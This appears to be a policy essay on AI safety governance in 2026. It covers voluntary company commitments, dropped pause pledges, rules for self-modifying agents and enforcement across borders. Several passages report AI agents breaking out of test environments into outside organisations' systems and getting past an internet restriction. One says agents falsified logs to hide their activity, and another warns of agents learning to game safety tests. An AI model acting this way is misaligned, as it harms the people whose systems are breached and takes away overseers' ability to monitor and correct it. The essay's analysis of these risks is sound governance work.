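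A published framework may not commit a company to much. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do in a given situation, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the index's reviewers found a similar problem in 2026. Companies still rarely quantify their thresholds, OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the approval of top executives.

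The G7's Hiroshima process asks companies to report on themselves, and 24 organisations did so in the first round. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), reviewers found the reports high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. A company could describe its process for managing risk without naming any risk or anything it had done about one. This weakness is due as much to the questionnaire as to the companies, and a second version of the questionnaire, released in May 2026, improves on the first. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed a report.

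### A stable score and a dropped pledge

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the only one of the three scorecards that researchers repeat regularly. Seven companies appear in both the summer 2025 and the 2026 editions. Their average score rose from 1.40 to 1.47, which is too little to mean much, since the indicators and the panel of experts changed slightly. Six of the seven improved a little, while xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The weakest area in the 2026 edition was "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in that area, and six of the nine failed.

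Anthropic's overall score was 2.64 in 2025 and 2.66 in 2026. Between those scores, the company dropped what was probably its most demanding promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and omits this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version also introduced risk reports, and the index credits the company with having outsiders review them. The public may therefore learn more about a dangerous model than before, but have less reason to expect Anthropic to stop working on it.

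The index's reviewers also found that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust requirements depending on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything durable to replace it.

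It is less clear whether any company broke the Seoul commitments by doing this. The companies promised there to hold back a model that is too dangerous, with no exception for a company that has dangerous competitors, so a framework that contains such an exception contradicts the promise. But a company does not breach the promise until a model crosses a threshold and the company carries on anyway, and the company decides where the threshold is.

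In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having an option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the index, they would use it only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Neither proposal specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge. A company can reasonably refuse to be the only one that stops, for the reasons Conitzer's game illustrates. Still, the public can hold a company to almost nothing in a promise like this, because no company can meet the conditions by itself.

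### How long outsiders waited to hear about incidents

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems while the companies were testing or training them. The dates when outsiders found out test the companies' openness better than any scorecard, because the companies had something embarrassing to report.

- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April.
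- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.
- An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Three months passed before Australia was told.
- On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI had reported this by 25 September.

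The delays have different explanations. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could not have told anyone earlier that it was responsible, because it didn't know. Slow detection may also account for some of Anthropic's delay. PYMNTS reported that some of the targeted organisations never noticed anything. A company can keep a promise to report incidents only if it notices them, and that is likely to get harder as agents run for longer with less supervision.

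The Medicare case counts most heavily against voluntary disclosure, but it probably did not break a specific promise. OpenAI said in the index's survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives companies 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, and California's law gives them 15 days. But both are meant to inform the authorities that supervise AI developers, and California's definition of an incident mostly requires a death or injury, so an Australian health agency could easily fall outside both rules.

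### The pauses, the shelved model and the evaluators

The same events also produced the best evidence that companies will sometimes hold back when no law requires it. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

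OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the strongest case in the companies' favour, because OpenAI gave up a product launch over its own test results, which is close to what companies committed to in Seoul. But shelving the public release does not rule out internal deployment.

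The pauses do not show that pledges to pause are effective. Anthropic had removed its pledge six months before it paused anything, and the companies acted only after their models had broken into other people's systems. The companies also decided themselves what to pause and when to resume. Fear of lawsuits, bad publicity and new laws could explain their behaviour equally well. The US government had already shown that it could force a halt in June, when the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 within days of its release.

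Anthropic promised on 12 September to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company appears to have announced since then that an evaluator has started work. The promise has no deadline, so it can't be overdue, but so far nobody outside the companies can confirm that it has been kept.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord, the most recent set of promises to the US government. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord describes four layers of control, including a company's internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. PYMNTS reported that it has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results.

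The Accord has some advantages over earlier texts. Google, Meta and xAI signed it, though they later stayed out of the Paris Declaration. It also involves an outside auditor, whereas the 2023 commitments had no mechanism for monitoring companies. The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023) defended those earlier commitments by arguing that soft law is quick and lets governments oversee companies without holding back innovation. The Accord's supporters can make the same arguments. The Accord did come quickly, eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but speed is more useful if someone learns from each version and improves the next. Wang and colleagues had recommended that commitments let the public verify compliance, and the Accord leaves this out.

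In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This matters more than the lack of penalties, because an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with some standard, and a company that writes its own standard can pass even a rigorous audit by making the standard undemanding. Brookings had suggested a remedy in July 2026, after AI executives proposed to the G7 that companies and governments share responsibility for oversight. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* argued that governments should accept the offer, but include civil society in setting the standards and make the results enforceable.

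*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions. Someone must be able to observe what a company does, a competent body must be able to make the company justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The Accord's auditor meets part of the first condition, although the public may never see what the auditor saw. A board committee can demand explanations, but it belongs to the company. Nothing in the Accord gives such a body the power to impose consequences.

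Existing law might impose some consequences for breaking voluntary commitments. When the 2023 commitments appeared, Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and that the promised tests and reports would give it evidence. A company that announces a safeguard and doesn't have it may be deceiving its customers. Enforcement of this kind works best for precise public promises, and would be hard to use against a company that promised "internal controls" and didn't publish the audit.

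### What the record can and cannot establish

We can't tell whether a promise changed a company's behavior without knowing what the company would have done otherwise. The scores don't measure this directly, but some of them are weak evidence that promises mattered little. In Wang and colleagues' study, the seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. Downs and his colleagues would expect this of a shallow agreement.

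The Seoul commitments offer a somewhat better test, because some companies signed and others did not. Among the three Chinese developers in the index, Z.ai signed while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, and none of them has published a framework. Signing made no visible difference there, although Chinese companies answer mainly to their own regulators and have less reason to publish voluntary policies. All of the Western companies in the index signed, so there are no Western non-signatories to compare them with. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can't have prompted them. Meta and xAI published theirs, or a first draft, around the February 2025 deadline, so the commitments probably had a modest effect by pushing those two to write something down.

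Because the commitments are vague, the scores could be too high or too low. Two members of Wang's team each scored every company on every indicator, and they initially disagreed on 117 of 480 scores, partly because the commitments were ambiguous. For a commitment that mentioned "protecting children", Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. A stricter reader could have withheld the point, and the commitment's wording doesn't settle which score is right.

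Relying on public documents may also make companies' scores too low or too high. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing publicly about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of compliance. Scores may be too high because companies write the documents on which researchers rely. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also found almost no case in which genuinely independent experts had reviewed a company's safety evaluations.

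This gap is largest for internal deployment. Only OpenAI told the institute how its outside testing related to its internal use of models, and it said outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. If a model had done something dangerous during that period, public documents might not have mentioned it, and the company's score would be the same.

### Whether governments did what they signed

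Researchers have paid much less attention to whether governments keep their side of these agreements. Governments have mostly kept their promises to study and discuss the problem. The Bletchley signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and in November 2024 the United States convened a network of government AI safety institutes, which agreed on six principles for assessing those risks. The G7 and the OECD built the Hiroshima reporting framework and revised it fifteen months later.

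The White House did less well. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies' 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the Biden administration said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities. But it set up no way to check whether they were complying. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and Congress has passed no comparable law. California, New York and Illinois have legislated instead, so some of the commitments are becoming state law.

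Governments have fallen short most clearly on setting the level of danger at which companies should stop. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 nations and the EU agreed to work together to identify thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. They hoped to have proposals to discuss before the next summit. Thirty months later, neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration sets any thresholds. The governments can say that they promised only to work on thresholds, not to agree on them. Each company still sets its own and can change them when a competitor gets ahead.

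## Applying a rule to a system that changes after it is assessed

A safety test covers one version of an AI system. If the system rewrites some of its tools overnight, the results apply to a slightly different system from the one running in the morning. Testing again after every change is impractical, so a rule has to specify which changes require a new test. Regulators already face a slower form of this problem when companies update ordinary software, and have written several rules for deciding when an old assessment is no longer good enough.

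Suppose a company builds an agent on a model trained with 3×10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps developers use to measure training. The agent rewrites its own tools every night. The company also fine-tunes the model on the agent's output, using 10²³ FLOP, or about 0.3% of the original training. Under each of these rules, does anyone have to assess the system again?

### Substantial modification

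Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider does this itself. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines in point 23. A change counts as substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

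- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined those changes in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation.

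These duties apply to the agent only if it has a high-risk purpose, so suppose it ranks job applicants. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already on the market when the duties begin in December 2027 is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that rewrites itself could therefore become subject to the Act without anyone at the company deciding to change it.

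The fine-tuning is fairly easy to plan for. The provider can describe in advance what data it will use, how it will test the result and how far accuracy may shift for different groups of applicants. The tools are harder to plan for, because the provider knows the agent will write some but not what they will do. If "pre-determined" means the provider must list the changes, any new tool that affects compliance requires a new assessment. If it means the provider must set limits on the system's behaviour, the agent can write any tool that stays within them.

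The second reading has some support. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, treats learning during use as exempt if it stays within the limits set in the risk assessment. The paper also lists new tools and agent scaffolding among the changes that can alter a system's risks. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the question.

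The second reading is more practical, but it gives providers a reason to set wide limits. A provider could write that the agent may create any tool it finds useful, and then claim to have foreseen every change. That claim shouldn't be enough, because the exemption also requires the provider to have assessed the changes, and nobody can assess an unlimited set of tools.

A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. A routine update to the first, fully covered by its provider's plan, could make the second less reliable even though nobody has changed it. The same could happen when one agent rewrites a tool that other agents use.

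The rule fits general-purpose agents least well. Substantial modification compares a system with what its provider originally assessed, and a general assistant has usually had no conformity assessment. CERRE also points out that the rules on changes of purpose suit a company that deliberately puts an assistant to a high-risk use, but not an agent that drifts into one by itself. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines would cover linked agents whose actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would help classify such agents, but they would usually still have no original assessment to be compared with.

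### The one-third guideline

The Act has separate rules for the model inside the agent. The model was trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold for presuming systemic risk, so its provider must evaluate it and reduce any risks found. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the obligations that follow from modifying such a model depend on who modifies it.

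If the original developer does the fine-tuning, the model legally remains the same model. Its lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to it later, so no amount of fine-tuning by the developer creates a new one. But the developer must keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to update their risk report when a model's capabilities change materially, which the code says could result from further training or access to additional tools. Of the EU texts, the code comes closest to covering the nightly rewrites, although the company decides which changes are material.

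If a different company does the fine-tuning, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training computation as an indication of such a change. For this model, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the fine-tuning used one hundredth of it.

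The calculation should also include the computation spent on generating private training data, including data the company discarded. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per word as generating text. If the company kept one sample in ten, the total would rise from 0.3% to about 1.4% of the original, still well below a third.

A company that fine-tunes a model every night, using 10²³ FLOP each time, would pass the threshold on the 101st night if the runs are counted together, which the guidelines leave open. A company that does not know the original figure and can't estimate it must use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold instead, which it would pass on the 34th night.

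It may also be unclear who has modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model that stays on the developer's servers. An agent cannot be a provider, so its changes must be attributed to a company. The same nightly routine could therefore have different legal consequences depending on where the weights are.

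The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This sensibly protects small companies that adapt other people's models, but it makes the threshold a poor way to detect self-improvement. Rewriting tools requires no training, so the evolved scaffold that tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on programming tasks would have added nothing toward the threshold.

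EU law deals better with an AI system that builds a successor. A new pre-training run makes a new model, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training begins. The law is weaker on internal deployment, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they go on the market. The guidelines do treat a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A regulator could argue that this includes a model that builds the company's next product, but the company could reply that this use is research of the kind the Act leaves out.

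### Change control plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed method for approving changes before they happen. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI devices recommends that a plan contain three parts:

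1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the new version and releasing it, with the results the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect each other.

If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Significant changes outside the plan, or to the plan itself, normally require a new application.

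An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows a health worker how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a plan for future changes. The rules for this type of device require a protocol with the metrics, acceptance criteria and methods for testing changes. Such testing is feasible because the usability of the pictures can be measured. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists could judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8% of the scans. A manufacturer can repeat a measurement like this after an update to see whether the software has got worse.

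If the example agent were a medical device, its fine-tuning might fit into a plan, though the manufacturer would have to justify training it on its own output instead of new patient data. The tools it creates each night would not fit, because the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and tools the agent has yet to think of are neither limited in number nor specified.

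| Rule | The original developer changes the agent | Another company changes it |
|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification, if the agent has a high-risk purpose | New assessment if an unplanned change affects compliance or purpose; more likely for the tools than for the fine-tuning | The same, and the other company becomes the provider |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No new model; continuous risk assessment | No new provider, because 0.3% is far below a third |
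| FDA change control plan, if the agent is a medical device | No new application for planned changes that pass their tests; probably one for the tools | The developer's plan does not cover it |

If an agent is neither high-risk nor a medical device, no rule in the table automatically requires a new assessment when it changes. The original developer has a continuing duty to monitor the model's risks, but another company making the same changes would not have that duty.

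### Company thresholds for AI research

Rules can also apply to what a system can do, regardless of which version is running. The three leading Western developers have capability thresholds for AI that improves AI. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's in its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), and Anthropic's in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Company | Threshold | Who judges | What follows |
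|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *High*: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. *Critical*: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | *High*: stronger security. *Critical*: a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
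| Anthropic | Two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | A published account of the risks and safeguards; since February 2026, no pledge to pause |
| Google DeepMind | *Acceleration*: AI has made progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020 to 2024. *Automation*: AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

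All three companies define a dangerous speed, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind set it at about twice the earlier pace, while OpenAI's Critical level requires five times. By the crude formula used earlier, AI would have to take over at least 80% of the work to produce a fivefold increase, compared with half for a doubling. One company could therefore reach its limit while a rival with the same technology was still far from its own.

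One strength of a speed threshold is that it counts gains from self-modification whether they come from new weights, better tools or a new scaffold. But speed can be confirmed only after the progress has happened. If a company takes three months to confirm that it is moving at five times the 2024 pace, it makes as much progress in that time as it would have made in fifteen months at the old pace. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning but is harder to measure.

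Anthropic's experience shows how difficult this measurement can be. Until February 2026, its policy included a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. When the company assessed Claude Opus 4.6 that month, the model had saturated most of the automated tests. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. The employees knew the work well, but they were judging their own employer's product, and 16 opinions are weak evidence for such an important decision.

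Someone also has to decide when a new version needs testing. OpenAI's framework covers major agents that the company uses only internally, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. The provision on small updates is a little circular, since OpenAI has to notice a gain before it knows to test for one. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a new assessment when a model had become notably more capable, meaning a gain equivalent to using four times the computation, or after six months of fine-tuning and other improvements.

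The six-month rule would require a reassessment of the example agent even if nobody had noticed a change, though the agent could go through about 180 versions first. A great advantage of a fixed schedule is that it doesn't depend on anyone understanding how the agent changed itself. The interval could be much shorter for an agent that changes every night than for a model whose weights and tools stay the same.

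### Proposals for a common threshold

Several organisations want governments to replace these company thresholds with a common one. They differ mainly on what should happen before anyone knows how to measure recursive self-improvement (RSI).

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes to start with measurement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before public release, and clear thresholds would determine when later versions need another evaluation. Independent assessors would also periodically examine developers' progress towards recursive self-improvement and their highly capable internal deployments. This would fill much of the gap in the EU rules, because the periodic assessments don't depend on a release.

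The Center could only recommend safeguards, not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. OpenAI's reason is that a new institution needs time to build expertise, which is fair, but OpenAI would also benefit from an evaluator with too few staff to finish on time.

In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for shared safety bars that determine when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane wrote that developers should meet the bars even if meeting some of them slows the growth of capabilities. He did not propose a number for any of the bars.

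In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, Brakel (2026) of the Future of Life Institute urged countries to press for these limits until researchers learn how to make recursive self-improvement safe. He attributed this demand to Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

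OpenAI's approach lets development continue until a developer fails to meet a safety bar. Brakel's puts the burden of proof on companies, which would have to limit RSI until research shows that it is safe. Amodei's proposed speed limits fall between the two, since companies could continue but only up to a certain pace. OpenAI's approach will seem reasonable to someone who expects a warning before serious harm, but someone who thinks the first clear sign may come too late has good reason to prefer Brakel's.

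### The objection that nobody can define or test RSI

Critics can object that a threshold is useless if nobody agrees what it measures, and OpenAI has itself described RSI in two ways. In June it described RSI as AI development that AI itself accelerates, and saw "early signs" of it in current systems. In September Lehane wrote that *fully autonomous* RSI, in which AI systems independently drive successive generations of more capable AI, "is not happening today". Both statements can be true, but a limit based on the first description would already apply to every large AI company, while one based on the second would not yet apply to any. Brakel's demand to limit the "use" of RSI is similarly ambiguous. It might mean that engineers should stop using AI to write training code, or only that they should not leave the whole process to it.

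OpenAI concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. A poor measure could be worse than none if it reassures people. Once crossing a threshold places burdens on companies, they will have a reason to choose measurements that keep them below it.

Governments often regulate with imperfect measures and correct them later. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, for example, creates only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut, and the Commission can change the threshold. This example offers limited reassurance because computation is easy to count, whereas two honest engineers could disagree widely about what share of their work AI had done.

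Governments can start measuring before they settle on a definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). They could require companies to report several figures now, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without help, the time between model generations and how much computing power AI agents control. None of these is RSI, but a sharp rise in all of them at once would be hard to dismiss. The figures would also give governments a baseline, which they will need whatever definition they choose. This supports OpenAI's plan to start with measurement, though it doesn't show that measurement alone is enough.

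Governments could also regulate how AI systems are changed or replaced, which avoids having to measure their ability. They could prohibit an AI system from starting a large training run, changing the weights of a model in use or approving its own successor unless a named person has agreed. Inspectors could check the records of these decisions without defining intelligence or autonomy. This would be the kind of sharp line that Conitzer thinks people would have to create. Its weakness is that the named person could defer to an opaque system, a risk Conitzer also warns about, and so leave the real decisions to the AI.

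A process rule for the agent that rewrites its tools every night could be modeled on the FDA's approach. The developer would decide in advance which files the agent may change and what access its tools may have. It would run a fixed set of safety tests each morning and restore the previous version if the agent failed one. People would review the agent thoroughly every few weeks, or at once if its scores jumped. Most of this could run automatically and cheaply, but keeping the tests secret from the agent and replacing them as it improved would be expensive. Both would be needed because an agent that rewrites itself to do well on tests may learn to pass the safety tests without becoming safer.

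## Detecting and punishing a breach across borders

Even a well-drafted rule for self-modifying AI achieves little unless someone can tell when a company breaks it and punish the company. Enforcement requires someone to notice an incident, establish who is responsible, decide that the incident broke a rule, and impose a penalty.

When Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, it detected the intrusion itself and reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. OpenAI worked out that the AI agents responsible were probably its own. The European Commission then began asking whether OpenAI had met its duties under EU law, but has not announced a finding or a fine.

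A company tempted to break a rule will care about how likely it is to be punished, which depends on all four steps succeeding. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, the company is punished in only 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of cases. Making one step certain raises this to 34%. If one step can't happen at all, the other three don't deter anyone, though they may still warn people of a danger.

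The table shows who could take each step today if the system is one that modifies itself and that a company uses only internally.

| Step | Inside the company | National or regional authorities | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Staff and automated monitoring | Whistleblowers, victims and companies' own reports; the EU can also demand documents | None with access |
| Establish who is responsible | Engineers, from the system's logs | Investigators, if they can get the logs | None with access |
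| Decide that it is a breach | Managers, judging by the company's own framework | The European Commission; American states' attorneys general and courts | None |
| Impose a cost | Managers can stop the system | Fines, market restrictions, court orders | None; individual states could use sanctions or export controls |

Authorities depend heavily on the company for the first two steps. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, Hardwareluxx reported. No regulator could have done that search without Anthropic's records. The records may also be unreliable. VOA cited a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company that lets an agent rewrite its own code therefore needs to keep the logs where the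 agent can't edit them. Otherwise, even the company may be unable to tell which version did what.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models, and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

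For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. (The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.) This may not be enough to deter a breach. In the earlier example from Conitzer's game, only a penalty above a quarter of the benefit deters a company from starting recursive self-improvement. If a company were sure it would have to pay €1.2 billion, the fine would deter it only if it expected to gain less than €4.8 billion. If it thought it had a 24% chance of paying, that threshold would fall to about €1.15 billion, and the leading companies presumably expect a successful process to be worth far more.

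Losing access to the EU market could cost a company more than the fine. A company that earned a fifth of its €40 billion annual revenue in the EU would lose €8 billion a year if the Commission forced it to withdraw its products. But withdrawal is a weak threat against a model that the company has never put on the market.

So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers whose models pose a systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies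 that build on other developers' models, which should help it notice problems that developers don't report.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies but might delay the decision until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

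The companies may have a good defence in the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

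The official's reading would let the Commission punish a break-in once a system has escaped, but it would be of little use for monitoring self-improvement. A model that rewrites itself for months without leaving the company's network would remain in the testing phase however capable it became. The theory from Bloomberg's sources is more promising for that case, because a duty to assess risks can apply before anything goes wrong. No court has ruled on either theory.

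### California, Illinois and the federal government

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly than the EU's rules do. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's emergency services office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and not punish employees who raise certain concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

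The state could learn about a self-modifying system from these reports before its release, but the company decides what its assessment covers, and the state receives only a summary. Illinois also requires companies to have an outside auditor check their compliance, which makes it harder for a company to claim a safeguard it doesn't have. California's maximum penalty is about a thousandth of the EU fine in the example above, but it may still matter to a company that fears the publicity or lawsuits that could follow a finding against it.

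The US federal government acted more forcefully than any state or the EU when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Because the order rested on national security, nobody had to show that Anthropic had broken a promise. The case shows that the government can act quickly against a developer, but not that it would do so to uphold an international agreement.

### The institution proposed in the Call for Control

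No international body has powers like these. The Call for Control suggested a body that would set standards, enable verification and convene states. The text on the President of the Republic of Finland's site also calls on UN members to build on existing international mechanisms, so the institution need not start from nothing.

Verification would help detect a breach, and perhaps identify who was responsible, if inspectors could see a developer's logs. Standards would provide a basis for deciding what counts as a breach, but the Call does not say who would decide, and it proposes no penalty. The institution would convene states, and each state would choose whether to act.

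Governments would also meet whenever a company's model crossed a capability threshold, even if the company had obeyed every rule. They wouldn't have to meet if a company broke a rule with a less capable model. The proposal is therefore closer to an early-warning system than to a court, and a warning is useful when a single company's model can affect many countries.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

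The United States and China have made each other a narrower promise, to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced this after Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, with the next exchange due by November. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) described a meeting before the summit as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had already held talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024.

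It is hard to tell whether the November exchange took place. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI, among other subjects, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes no separate session of the dialogue. It reports that the two governments have agreed in principle to "explore" a way of notifying each other, though how it would work and what it would cover are still unclear. That sounds weaker than the channel announced in September.

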